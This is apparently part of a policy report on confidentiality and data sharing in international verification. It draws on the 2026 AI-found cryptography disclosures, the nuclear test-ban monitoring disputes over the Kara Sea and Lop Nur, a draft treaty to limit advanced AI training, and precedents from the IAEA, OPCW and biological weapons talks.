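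If that holds for verification, a body can't do much for its own reputation by announcing how transparent it is. Open data would help mainly because NGOs and other governments could examine it and publicly vouch for the finding. The result also helps the case for secrecy, since a credible government could vouch for the finding after examining the data in private. However, both experiments measured attitudes to organisations, and a person may trust an inspectorate but doubt a particular accusation.

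### Can a trusted second party vouch for a secret finding?

Supporters of confidentiality can reply that the public doesn't need the data if someone it trusts has seen them. A second party that sees the records and always confirms a genuine finding can raise the belief of the reader with 20% suspicion. If the reader thinks this party would back an invented accusation one time in ten, the chance that both would allege a violation whether or not one occurred falls to 20% × 10% = 2%. Belief rises to 72%, as it did with open data. If the second party would back an invented accusation half the time, belief reaches 46%. If it is a loyal ally that would back any accusation, belief stays at 32%.

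A real case of vouching came on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

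The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms, and when asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred journalists to the NSA.

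On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They defended such testing by arguing that cryptographic "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", which is close to the case for outside scrutiny.

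The vouching seems to have persuaded at least some experts that there was a real discovery. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the matter "real and important", partly because the NSA does not make such statements lightly. He also thought the more panicked reactions were unwarranted.

It was much less successful in conveying how serious the discovery was. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but outsiders could hardly have had such evidence while the details were secret. Schneier guessed from an NSA list of methods that operators should look for that the discovery weakened elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of methods. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic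 cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) describes how speculation grew increasingly dire in the absence of information, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) worried that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that would themselves cause failures.

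A verification body could easily face the same difficulty. A second party might confirm that a data centre had exceeded the limit but not be allowed to say whether it did so by 4% or by a factor of four, and the council's response would presumably depend on the size of the breach.

Britain was also not a very independent source. Whitehouse said that the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin's account doesn't explain how the agency checked it. A reader who distrusted the NSA would have little reason to be reassured. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, and asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Soghoian nevertheless calls the NSA the most useful source of technical information in the affair. Its practical advice contained details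 that outsiders could analyse for themselves, but its reassurances contained no such details.

Anthropic had handled another set of results differently. On 16 November it gave several outside cryptographers its work on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. As rumours spread online, researchers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess advances of this kind (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Anthropic published the lattice work on 30 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. The group concluded that using the new attack against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. It also expected the attack to improve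 and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods. CIRG didn't catch Anthropic in an error, but it told outsiders how much the discovery mattered and gave reasons that other cryptographers could examine.

The two discoveries don't make a fair comparison, because Anthropic could publish a highly impractical attack at little risk, while details of a weakness in systems already in use might help criminals or hostile governments. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Openness also didn't prevent confusion. Soghoian found people mixing up the published discovery with the secret one. Still, the lattice case shows that outsiders can examine sensitive work before its release and then speak about it freely, whereas the people who know about the secret discovery are, according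 to Soghoian, sworn to secrecy.

Vouching would probably be harder in an arms-control dispute. Nobody was accused in the cryptography case, and the American and British governments were announcing bad news about systems their own countries use. An accused state would have strong reason to deny a finding, and its friends would have reason to back the denial. British support for an American accusation against China would do little to persuade the Chinese government.

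The most convincing witness would be an expert chosen by the accused state's allies. If the suspicious reader thought such an expert would back an invented accusation only one time in a hundred, the expert's backing would make the reader 82% confident that the accusation was true, almost as confident as if the reader trusted the body completely. But the expert might refuse to confirm a true finding, and people who can't see the records couldn't tell whether the refusal was honest.

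## Sharing data among governments but not with the public

Members-only sharing gives the data to every government in the agreement but not to the public. If a country were accused of a violation, both its allies and its accusers could examine the evidence. Records from firms and armed forces would not be published, and no single government or secretariat would control the evidence.

The nuclear test-ban system in Vienna comes closest to this design. Disputes over a tremor near a Russian test site in 1997 and another near a Chinese one in 2020 show how far shared data can settle such disagreements.

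### What test-ban members receive

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. To detect them, the CTBTO runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), which had 307 working facilities in February 2026 out of a planned 337. Most detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and the rest test the air for radioactive material. Computers and analysts at the organisation's International Data Centre turn the signals into lists of events with the estimated place, time and size of each.

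The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives every member government a right to all data from its monitoring network, raw and processed. Access must be "equal, open, convenient and timely". Members can also ask for the techniques the data centre uses, so they can check its method as well as its readings. The treaty is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia. The CTBTO runs the network provisionally and gives the data to the countries that have signed, including those three.

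The organisation's staff supply data and some cautious findings, and member governments decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. The organisation's data centre screens out events that look like earthquakes or mining blasts, but the treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, leaves "final judgements" about the nature of any event to those governments.

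The treaty also protects confidential information. The organisation may ask only for what it needs and must protect anything it learns about civil and military sites. Governments must also protect whatever the organisation sends them in confidence. These duties take priority over the duty to share, but they rarely matter for seismic readings, which show only how the ground moved.

Confidentiality rules would matter much more for on-site inspections, which can begin only once the treaty is in force. The inspection team could not include citizens of the accusing or the accused country. The inspected government would have 48 hours to comment on the draft report and to identify information unrelated to the inspection that should stay inside the secretariat. The head of the organisation would accept those changes where possible and then send the report to every member. Sensor readings, by contrast,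 go to all members automatically.

Outside scientists have no right to the data, but they can apply to the CTBTO for access through its virtual Data Exploitation Centre. They have to propose a research project and sign a contract on how they will use the data. Researchers have used the network's data to study whale migration and to predict monsoon rains. Host countries own and operate their stations, and the treaty does not restrict scientific exchange, so a host can also publish what its own station records.

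### Strengths and weak points

The CTBTO makes no accusations, so this design largely removes the fear that the body will invent one. A government might still suspect the staff of altering a record, but every member could check that record. Smaller countries gain the most from this access because they gather little intelligence of their own.

Many governments have nobody who can read a seismic record. The protocol partly addresses this by offering members free expert analysis and help in setting up their own data centres. But all members can see the results of any analysis done for one of them. A small country that asks for help with a suspicious event may therefore alert the suspect, while a country with its own laboratory can investigate in private.

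The network also depends on the cooperation of the countries it monitors. The protocol requires the 50 primary seismic stations to transmit continuously, but a host that owns the equipment can switch it off. In a 2020 report, the US government accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors there, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. Other members can see when a station stops transmitting, but they can't tell from that alone whether the host is hiding something or repairing a cable. Until the treaty is in force, the host isn't breaking a binding rule by withholding the data.

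Members can withhold money as well as data. In August 2026, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, noted that the United States still owed its contribution for the year.

### The Kara Sea tremor of 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. US intelligence had recently noticed new activity at the site. Late that month the *Washington Times* reported that US officials suspected an underground nuclear test, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*. Russia denied conducting one. A Russian test would have been awkward for President Clinton, who was about to ask the Senate to ratify the test-ban treaty.

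University seismologists did not have to wait for the government to settle the matter. In September, *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*, by the Yale seismologist Park, described how colleagues had downloaded records from stations in Norway, Finland and Russia that were open to anyone with a modem.

The seismologists first located the tremor by comparing when its waves reached different stations. With data from only one or two stations, the possible area covered much of Novaya Zemlya and the surrounding sea, so the tremor could have started at the test site. As the researchers added stations, the area shrank to a small patch off the island's east coast. The tremor had started beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site.

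They also compared compressional and shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards and mostly produces compressional waves, which travel through rock much as sound travels through air. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which can produce strong shear waves that move the ground sideways. The researchers faxed each other records of the August tremor and of earlier earthquakes and tests in the area. The August tremor had large shear waves, like the earlier earthquakes. Arms Control Today's *Testing the CTB Regime* pointed out that a tiny aftershock had also followed at the same spot several hours later. Aftershocks are typical of earthquakes.

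In mid-September the Associated Press reported that a secret Air Force study had also placed the tremor well offshore. By 20 October Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, described a strong consensus among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that it was a small earthquake. The CIA conceded on 4 November. A panel appointed by its director, George Tenet, had concluded that the tremor was "almost certainly" not nuclear and had nothing to do with the test site. The panel consisted of two physicists, a former deputy director of the agency and a vice president of a nuclear weapons laboratory. It still would not say for certain that the tremor was an earthquake, according to the statement quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Accepts 'Seismic Event' Was Not Russian Test* (1997).

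Open data let people outside government find the mistake within weeks and explain it in terms that other experts could check, but the American government took more than eleven weeks to admit it. The panel concluded that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site that month. Russia said they were permitted tests with no nuclear explosion, and a seismic record of an earthquake 130 kilometres away could not show whether that was true.

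The case is better evidence for publishing data than for sharing it only among governments, because the academics used data from stations open to everyone. If only governments had held the records, official seismologists in Norway or Britain could have reached the same conclusion, but their governments, as allies, might have preferred not to contradict Washington in public.

People also disagreed about what the episode meant for the treaty. *Arms Control Today*, whose publisher supports the test ban, argued that the monitoring network had worked well. Although unfinished, the network had located a tremor as strong as an explosion of about 100 tons of TNT and detected an aftershock equivalent to about 10 tons. The CIA's panel thought the episode showed how hard it is to identify very small tests. The next dispute gave the panel's view more support.

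### The Lop Nur allegation of 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear test explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China had hidden the tests by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

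Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day that its network "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). He said the network can detect test explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement while rejecting the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). A ministry spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to restart its own tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) records that Chinese officials also called the allegations "entirely without basis".

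On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. ThePrint reported that the station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's network.

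That day the CTBTO (2026) issued a second statement saying that the network had in fact recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said the cause could not be determined with confidence from this data alone.

Both statements can be true, because a signal can be too weak to count as consistent with a test and still come from one. But the first sounds as if it clears China, and for eleven days it was all the public had from the organisation. Member governments with good analysts could have checked the data for 9:18 on 22 June themselves as soon as they knew the time. Everyone else depended on the CTBTO's wording. The first statement also came close to a judgement that the treaty leaves to governments, which may be hard to avoid when journalists are asking whether China tested a bomb.

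On 23 February, Floyd (2026) told the Geneva conference in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* that the network registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of all of them, and that it "was never meant to stand alone". The treaty provides other tools for such cases, such as formal requests for clarification and on-site inspections, but they can be used only if the treaty is in force.

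### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, detected a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single station, and that it could not locate the source precisely. It could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the signal was weak and that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence".

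Analysts who relied on public sources had even less evidence. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite pictures of the site's northern tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched public earthquake databases, which listed no event at Lop Nur that day and did not contain what the CTBTO's network had recorded.

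In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) reanalysed the network's data with a more sensitive method. The data centre's standard software looks for sudden rises in ground motion. Kitov instead used recordings of 76 known events as templates and searched for weaker signals of the same shape, a technique that can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. The search found 30 possible events over three days in a wide area around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. The data centre's reviewed list had only one event for that day, at 10:38, which Kitov considered too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test.

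Kitov's results show that the standard list omits many small events in the region, but they do not identify a nuclear test. A computer generated the 30 candidates, and no analyst had reviewed them. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining or other industry, and Kitov does not match any of them to the 9:18 signal.

In its August assessment SWP went further towards the American view. It reported an American estimate that the event had the force of 10 tons of TNT. A cavity in rock can reduce the apparent force of an explosion 20 to 40 times, so the real figure could have been

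10 tons × 20 = 200 tons to 10 tons × 40 = 400 tons

SWP argued that this would be too powerful for a permitted experiment. It also suggested that the second signal, 12 seconds later, was the cavity collapsing.

The figure of 200 to 400 tons assumes that China used a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without a cavity, about 10 tons of ordinary explosive might have produced a similar signal. The collapse theory requires both events to have happened in the same place, but the coordinates in the CTBTO's second statement put them roughly 60 kilometres apart. With signals this weak, the coordinates could easily be wrong, but then they can't support the theory either. SWP itself called the evidence inconclusive and thought the United States could help by releasing more information, though it accepted that Washington might have intelligence sources to protect. Yeaw had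 declined to tell NPR whether the government had any evidence beyond the seismic readings.

### What access changed in 2026

Sharing the data kept American officials from presenting the seismic evidence as something only they could interpret, because experts elsewhere could study the same event and publicly disagree about how much it proved. On the day of the second CTBTO statement, PISM noted that no other government had confirmed the allegation. Sharing also made it harder for China to maintain that nothing had happened, because an organisation whose earlier statement China had quoted confirmed a signal.

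But access could not add information that the sensors had missed. In 1997 the researchers added stations until the possible area became small. In 2020 NORSAR had usable data from only one station, and having ten laboratories study the same weak recording would not have added data. Adding sensors helps more reliably than widening access. Kitov notes that grouping sensors into an array improves a station's ability to detect weak signals in proportion to the square root of the number of sensors. Ideally, 16 sensors would pick up a signal a quarter as strong as one sensor could.

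That also helps explain why an event equivalent to about 10 tons was informative in 1997 but not in 2020. The 1997 Kara Sea aftershock, which no one could have identified from its size alone, came from the same spot as a larger tremor that several stations had already located.

Access to the data also did not lead any member to examine it in time. Members had been able to see the data for more than five years before the United States made its accusation, and by then any chance of an early inspection had long passed. A government that wants members-only sharing to deter cheating has to assume that some member will search the data, notice a small event and be willing to say so.

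### When the other members are the rivals

The test-ban system works partly because seismic waves cross borders. A station in Kazakhstan could record an event in China without China's help, and publishing the recording would reveal little else about China. Much less can be learned about a data centre from outside. Satellites can detect a large one and measure some of its heat, but only records inside the building show what the chips were computing. Workload records are therefore more like the findings of an on-site inspection than seismic readings, and even under the test-ban treaty, inspection reports are filtered before members see them.

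Under the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, members-only sharing doesn't protect a state from a rival inside the agreement. The earlier example, in which a party gains 10 by joining and each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking, can show how much difference this makes. If all 187 signatories of the test-ban treaty had two readers each, the chance of a leak would be

1 − 0.999³⁷⁴ ≈ 31%

The party would still join if the harm from a leak were less than about 32, since 31% of 32 is about 10. Members-only sharing therefore lets the party hand over data about three times as sensitive as it could publish. But if the rival it fears is a member, the harm is certain and that advantage disappears. Even then, members-only sharing would keep the data from criminals and countries outside the agreement, which matters for model weights.

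### A draft treaty for two powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed proposals for an AI treaty. The institute is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the forty-country example, and would require approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site.

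The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council running the agreement, and they could add others later. A technical body under the council would collect the data. Every 90 days, each country would send this body an updated register of its chip clusters, with their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Before starting a training run above 10²² operations, a country would have to let the body's staff see all the code and training data. The body could also ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished model.

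Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, and the body "does not filter or withhold information" from either. Scher and colleagues think the two governments would insist on using their own analysts and intelligence services to check compliance, so the researchers designed the body to support that work. They accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information, but consider a race to superintelligence much more dangerous.

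This is a radical solution to the problem of trust between two powers. A secretariat that can't withhold anything can't secretly favour either side. But since it can't filter information after collecting it, secrecy depends on limiting what it collects. Under the draft, staff could examine but not copy code and data at the site, under supervision and with a log of who saw what. Inspectors could not take storage devices away. Military and other sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

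Governments would still learn some of each other's secrets. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in person, after verifying that its code used only techniques from an approved list, and this would teach them a good deal about the code. The list limits the harm, because a run that uses only approved techniques should contain no secret new method. But it wouldn't protect the training data, which Scher and colleagues expect may include health records, trade secrets and classified material. A country that later withdrew from the agreement would have to give up its large chip clusters but would keep what its inspectors had learned.

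The draft is also unclear about whether governments would receive model weights, the most valuable secret involved. If the technical body receives a copy of a model, Article X appears to require it to pass the copy to both governments. Another article bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues presumably intend this ban as an exception to Article X, but the draft doesn't say which rule takes priority. A laboratory would want that settled before handing over its weights.

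### What everyone else would receive

Other countries would have far weaker rights to information than the United States and China. They would have to declare their chips, and the technical body would send those declarations to the two powers. The draft gives other countries no general right to the body's data.

| Information | United States and China | Other members | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and monitoring data | Everything the body holds | No general right | No general right |
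| Evidence in a dispute | Everything the body holds | What the council considers appropriate | No general right |
| Results of model tests | Everything the body holds | Possibly a summary | Only in exceptional cases |
| Council discussions | Full members | Only countries the council invites | None |

The exceptions are cases where the head of the technical body thinks releasing details may be needed to reduce the risk of human extinction. Other members could gather their own intelligence, take part in some inspections and send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict. Any member could raise a concern about another, which would have five days to explain itself. Countries that later joined the council would get more say, but Article X names only the United States and China as recipients of everything.

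In the test-ban system, by contrast, the smallest member has the same right to the data as the United States and can ask for free help interpreting it. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that power over AI is unequal anyway, and that an agreement with few decision-makers can react faster. Sharing less widely also protects secrets from thieves and from countries that might join only to learn from others. These are good reasons to limit who sees training code, but weaker reasons to hide the evidence behind an accusation from the accused country.

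If the United States and China both accused a third country of running a secret project, the two accusers would hold all the monitoring data and control the council that judges the case. The draft would allow military attacks on the accused country's AI facilities as a last resort. An attacker would have to publish a statement naming its targets and its conditions for stopping, but the draft does not require it to publish its evidence. The accused country might have to respond within days, and the draft gives it no explicit right to see that evidence.

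If the United States accused China instead, each would have the same data, as they did over Lop Nur, and they could disagree in the same way. China could also block a special inspection, because the council would need to approve it by consensus. Other countries would have less to contribute, which is the main difference from Lop Nur. In 2026 a Norwegian foundation was able to say publicly that the American evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. Under the draft treaty, a Norwegian laboratory would probably have to ask the council for the data, and either the United States or China could refuse.

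### Sharing some kinds of data more widely

An AI agreement could separate more and less sensitive data, as the test-ban treaty does with inspection reports and sensor readings. All members might receive the less sensitive records, while only a smaller group received the detailed ones. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for the years before a full treaty. In an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most important AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of their data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large data centres and models they had. Scher and colleagues also regard electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence, and so easier to share.

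The filter in the test-ban treaty may be a better model than Article X for the detailed records. Inspectors from countries outside the dispute could examine the logs, and the inspected government could ask them to remove anything irrelevant before the report went to all members. The United States and China might refuse to rely on such inspectors, which is the problem Article X was meant to solve. They could still receive the full records when the agreement required it. The other members would receive the filtered report, which is more than the draft now promises them.

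Sharing only the simpler records would leave some disputes unresolved. For the data centre with the flat power load, all forty governments could have the meter readings and the chip count and still be unable to check how the operator had split its chips.

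## Does confidentiality bring governments and firms in?

The case for confidentiality rests on a prediction that governments and firms will cooperate with a body that can keep their secrets and avoid one that can't. Several international bodies have changed their secrecy rules or failed to keep information secret as promised, and their members' reactions are a rough test of this prediction.

A government can cooperate by joining an agreement, letting inspectors in once it has joined, or sharing intelligence about another country. The most systematic evidence concerns intelligence sharing, which is a very different decision from the one the United States and China would face over an AI treaty.

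### Intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that a government may keep quiet about a rival's secret nuclear plant because sharing the evidence would reveal how the government got it, and the people it was watching would then change their behaviour. Their book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), gives an example from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. After Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders learned that others could see the mass graves, and had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

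If a government announces its conclusion but withholds the evidence, others will discount the accusation because the government usually has a stake in the outcome. Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that receives the evidence in confidence, checks it against other information and publishes only its own conclusion.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a government's choice. Suppose exposing a rival is worth 10 to the government if everyone believes the charge, and losing the source is worth −15. Other countries give an accusation without evidence a fifth of the weight they give full evidence, and a trusted body's conclusion four fifths. The body has a 10% chance of leaking the source.

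| What the government does | Benefit | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes all the evidence | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Publishes only its conclusion | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives the evidence to the body | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The body doesn't need to be leakproof. With these values, the government would prefer using the body to making a bare accusation as long as the chance of a leak stayed below 40%, because 8 − 15 × 0.4 = 2. An official interviewed by Carnegie and Carson said members expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. The systems were still useful because they kept out almost everyone else, but that would not reassure a government whose main rival was one of those countries.

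The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Since the early 1970s, its standard inspection agreement has barred it from passing on what it learns in a country, except to its governing board and to staff who need to know. It can publish summaries only if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. These rules protect the country under inspection, whereas Carnegie and Carson studied protection for governments that give the agency intelligence about other countries.

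The agency used to mainly check what governments declared. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme, and the agency began to accept intelligence from member governments, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book. Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

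### How far to trust the result

Carnegie and Carson compare the years before and after the reform, but much else changed in the early 1990s. The Soviet Union collapsed, and the discovery in Iraq gave governments a new reason to warn the agency about secret sites. Carnegie and Carson think the end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible, but it could also have increased intelligence sharing directly. The agency had also become more willing to use intelligence at all, which would probably have increased sharing somewhat even if its secrecy had not improved.

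Their theory also makes the more specific prediction that governments will use the confidential channel mainly against rivals, because they don't want to expose their friends. This helps a little in separating the reform's effect from the general trend. Suppose that after the reform a government's yearly tips rose from 2 to 10 about rivals and from 2 to 4 about friends. If the general trend added 2 tips in each group, the reform would account for the other 6 about rivals. But the end of the Cold War may have changed Washington's interest in its rivals more than its interest in its friends, in which case some of those 6 would have come without the reform.

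Secret tips are also hard to count. Carnegie and Carson's replication record lists documents from the CIA's public reading room, the IAEA and several historical archives, where a tip that remains secret won't appear. A successful confidentiality system could therefore make the increase look smaller than it was, and it would look larger if the IAEA became more open about its sources.

The fall in suspected facilities is even harder to interpret. More tips should at first create more suspicion, so the fall is impressive if tips really did increase. But at about the same time, South Africa dismantled its bombs and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other, for reasons that had little to do with tips to the IAEA.

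A trusted channel probably leads governments to share some intelligence they would otherwise have withheld, though how much is uncertain. The study also concerns governments informing on others, so it can't show whether confidentiality persuades them to join an agreement or open their own sites.

A confidential tip can even make the accused country less willing to take part. In a closed session in February 1993, the IAEA's board looked at American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and backed a demand to inspect the sites. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Secrecy had helped the IAEA get the American photographs, but it could not make the inspection acceptable to a country that probably had something to hide.

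### Power for the countries with spies

Carnegie and Carson concede that a confidential channel gives influence to the countries with the most intelligence. A government can share evidence about its rivals but not its friends, and the body receiving it cannot know what is missing. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but the government kept quiet.

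According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country, and this has led the agency to examine countries such as Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan. Intelligence is only part of the explanation, since Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has far fewer rights to inspect there. Still, Iran has complained that the agency uses intelligence from Iran's enemies, and a country in that position cannot show that the selection was unfair.

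The other cost Carnegie and Carson concede is opacity. They write that because member governments must trust the staff to judge evidence the governments can't see, there is a greater risk of corruption and of judgements that look unaccountable. They think careful procedures and a record of rejecting weak evidence can protect a body's reputation. They also suggest that its reputation may be protected by outsiders' uncertainty about who gave it what, which may be true but gives outsiders little reason to trust the body.

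For AI, this channel would matter most in finding undeclared data centres. The United States and China might each give a verification body excellent evidence about the other's sites, but none about sites belonging to either country's allies. The body would need its own sensors or inspections to cover those sites.

Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of the international organisations in their data have some process for handling sensitive information. Their work on trade is closer to the position of AI firms. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to reveal its firms' input costs, so the European Union couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding a violation. Carnegie and Carson report that governments submitted more commercially sensitive material after the World Trade Organization (WTO) strengthened its secrecy rules. But they measure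 this partly by counting redactions (blacked-out passages), which could increase because firms are supplying more secrets or because governments are hiding material they used to disclose.

### Chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging precedent for industry. It allows international inspectors into commercial factories, and 193 countries have joined. It has a detailed confidentiality annex, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*.

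The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may request only the minimum information it needs. If a government marks its information as confidential, the OPCW has to treat it that way. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that have nothing to do with the treaty. They can leave sensitive photographs and plans locked up at the factory, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. The OPCW gives a government at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that government's territory.

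The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (1997) adds a classification system so that the organisation can protect its most sensitive papers more than routine ones.

The annex leaves firms with some risk. The head of the organisation can discipline an employee who leaks and, in serious cases, waive the employee's legal immunity. But the organisation is not liable for leaks, so a company that lost a valuable formula could not claim compensation from it.

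Even under these rules, all member governments routinely receive each other's declarations and general reports on the results of verification. The public gets only general information, unless the country concerned agrees to release more. Industry therefore accepted sharing among member governments, with tighter limits on what inspectors see inside a plant.

American chemical companies helped to write the treaty's monitoring procedures, and CSIS, a research institute in Washington, calls them a valuable partner in that work. Companies that help to design an inspection can point out which room or document would expose a trade secret, and negotiators can often find another way to check what they need.

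The companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so American exporters would have lost some customers if the United States had refused to join. The annex may have made inspections tolerable, but we can't separate its effect from that of the trade rules, because every member joined under both. An AI agreement could combine confidentiality protections with limits on sales of advanced chips to non-members.

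### The biological weapons talks of 2001

Governments tried to write similar inspection rules for biological weapons and failed. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no formal verification system. Negotiations to add one began in 1995 and collapsed in July 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

Biotechnology companies feared losing their most valuable possessions to inspectors. According to a 1999 bill in the US Congress, quoted in Woollett's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a single bacterial strain could represent much of a company's investment, and losing one could cost billions of dollars. Bacteria reproduce, so a thief with a tiny sample could grow as much as they wanted, just as someone who stole model weights could make unlimited copies.

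American companies also became more wary of foreign inspectors after a visit that the US State Department handled poorly. In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an arrangement between Russia, the United States and Britain.

Commercial secrecy was one of many objections the American negotiator Donald Mahley raised when he rejected the draft. According to the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the United States had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed too often for anyone to keep an accurate list. The draft would have required governments to declare only some of them, and inspectors would have visited only a sample of those. If a country had 20,000 relevant sites and declared 400, and inspectors visited 20 of those a year, the average relevant site would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a visit each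 year.

Mahley also said that inspections would endanger research on defences against biological weapons, that some governments wanted to use the talks to weaken export controls, and that the US Senate would probably not approve the result. The United States judged that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information.

Mahley argued that trade secrets were harder to protect in biology than in chemistry. A plant's overall capacity might reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment might show how it kept costs down. A company could use the draft's protections to withhold this information, but doing so might make it look guilty, like the data-centre operator that withholds its logs.

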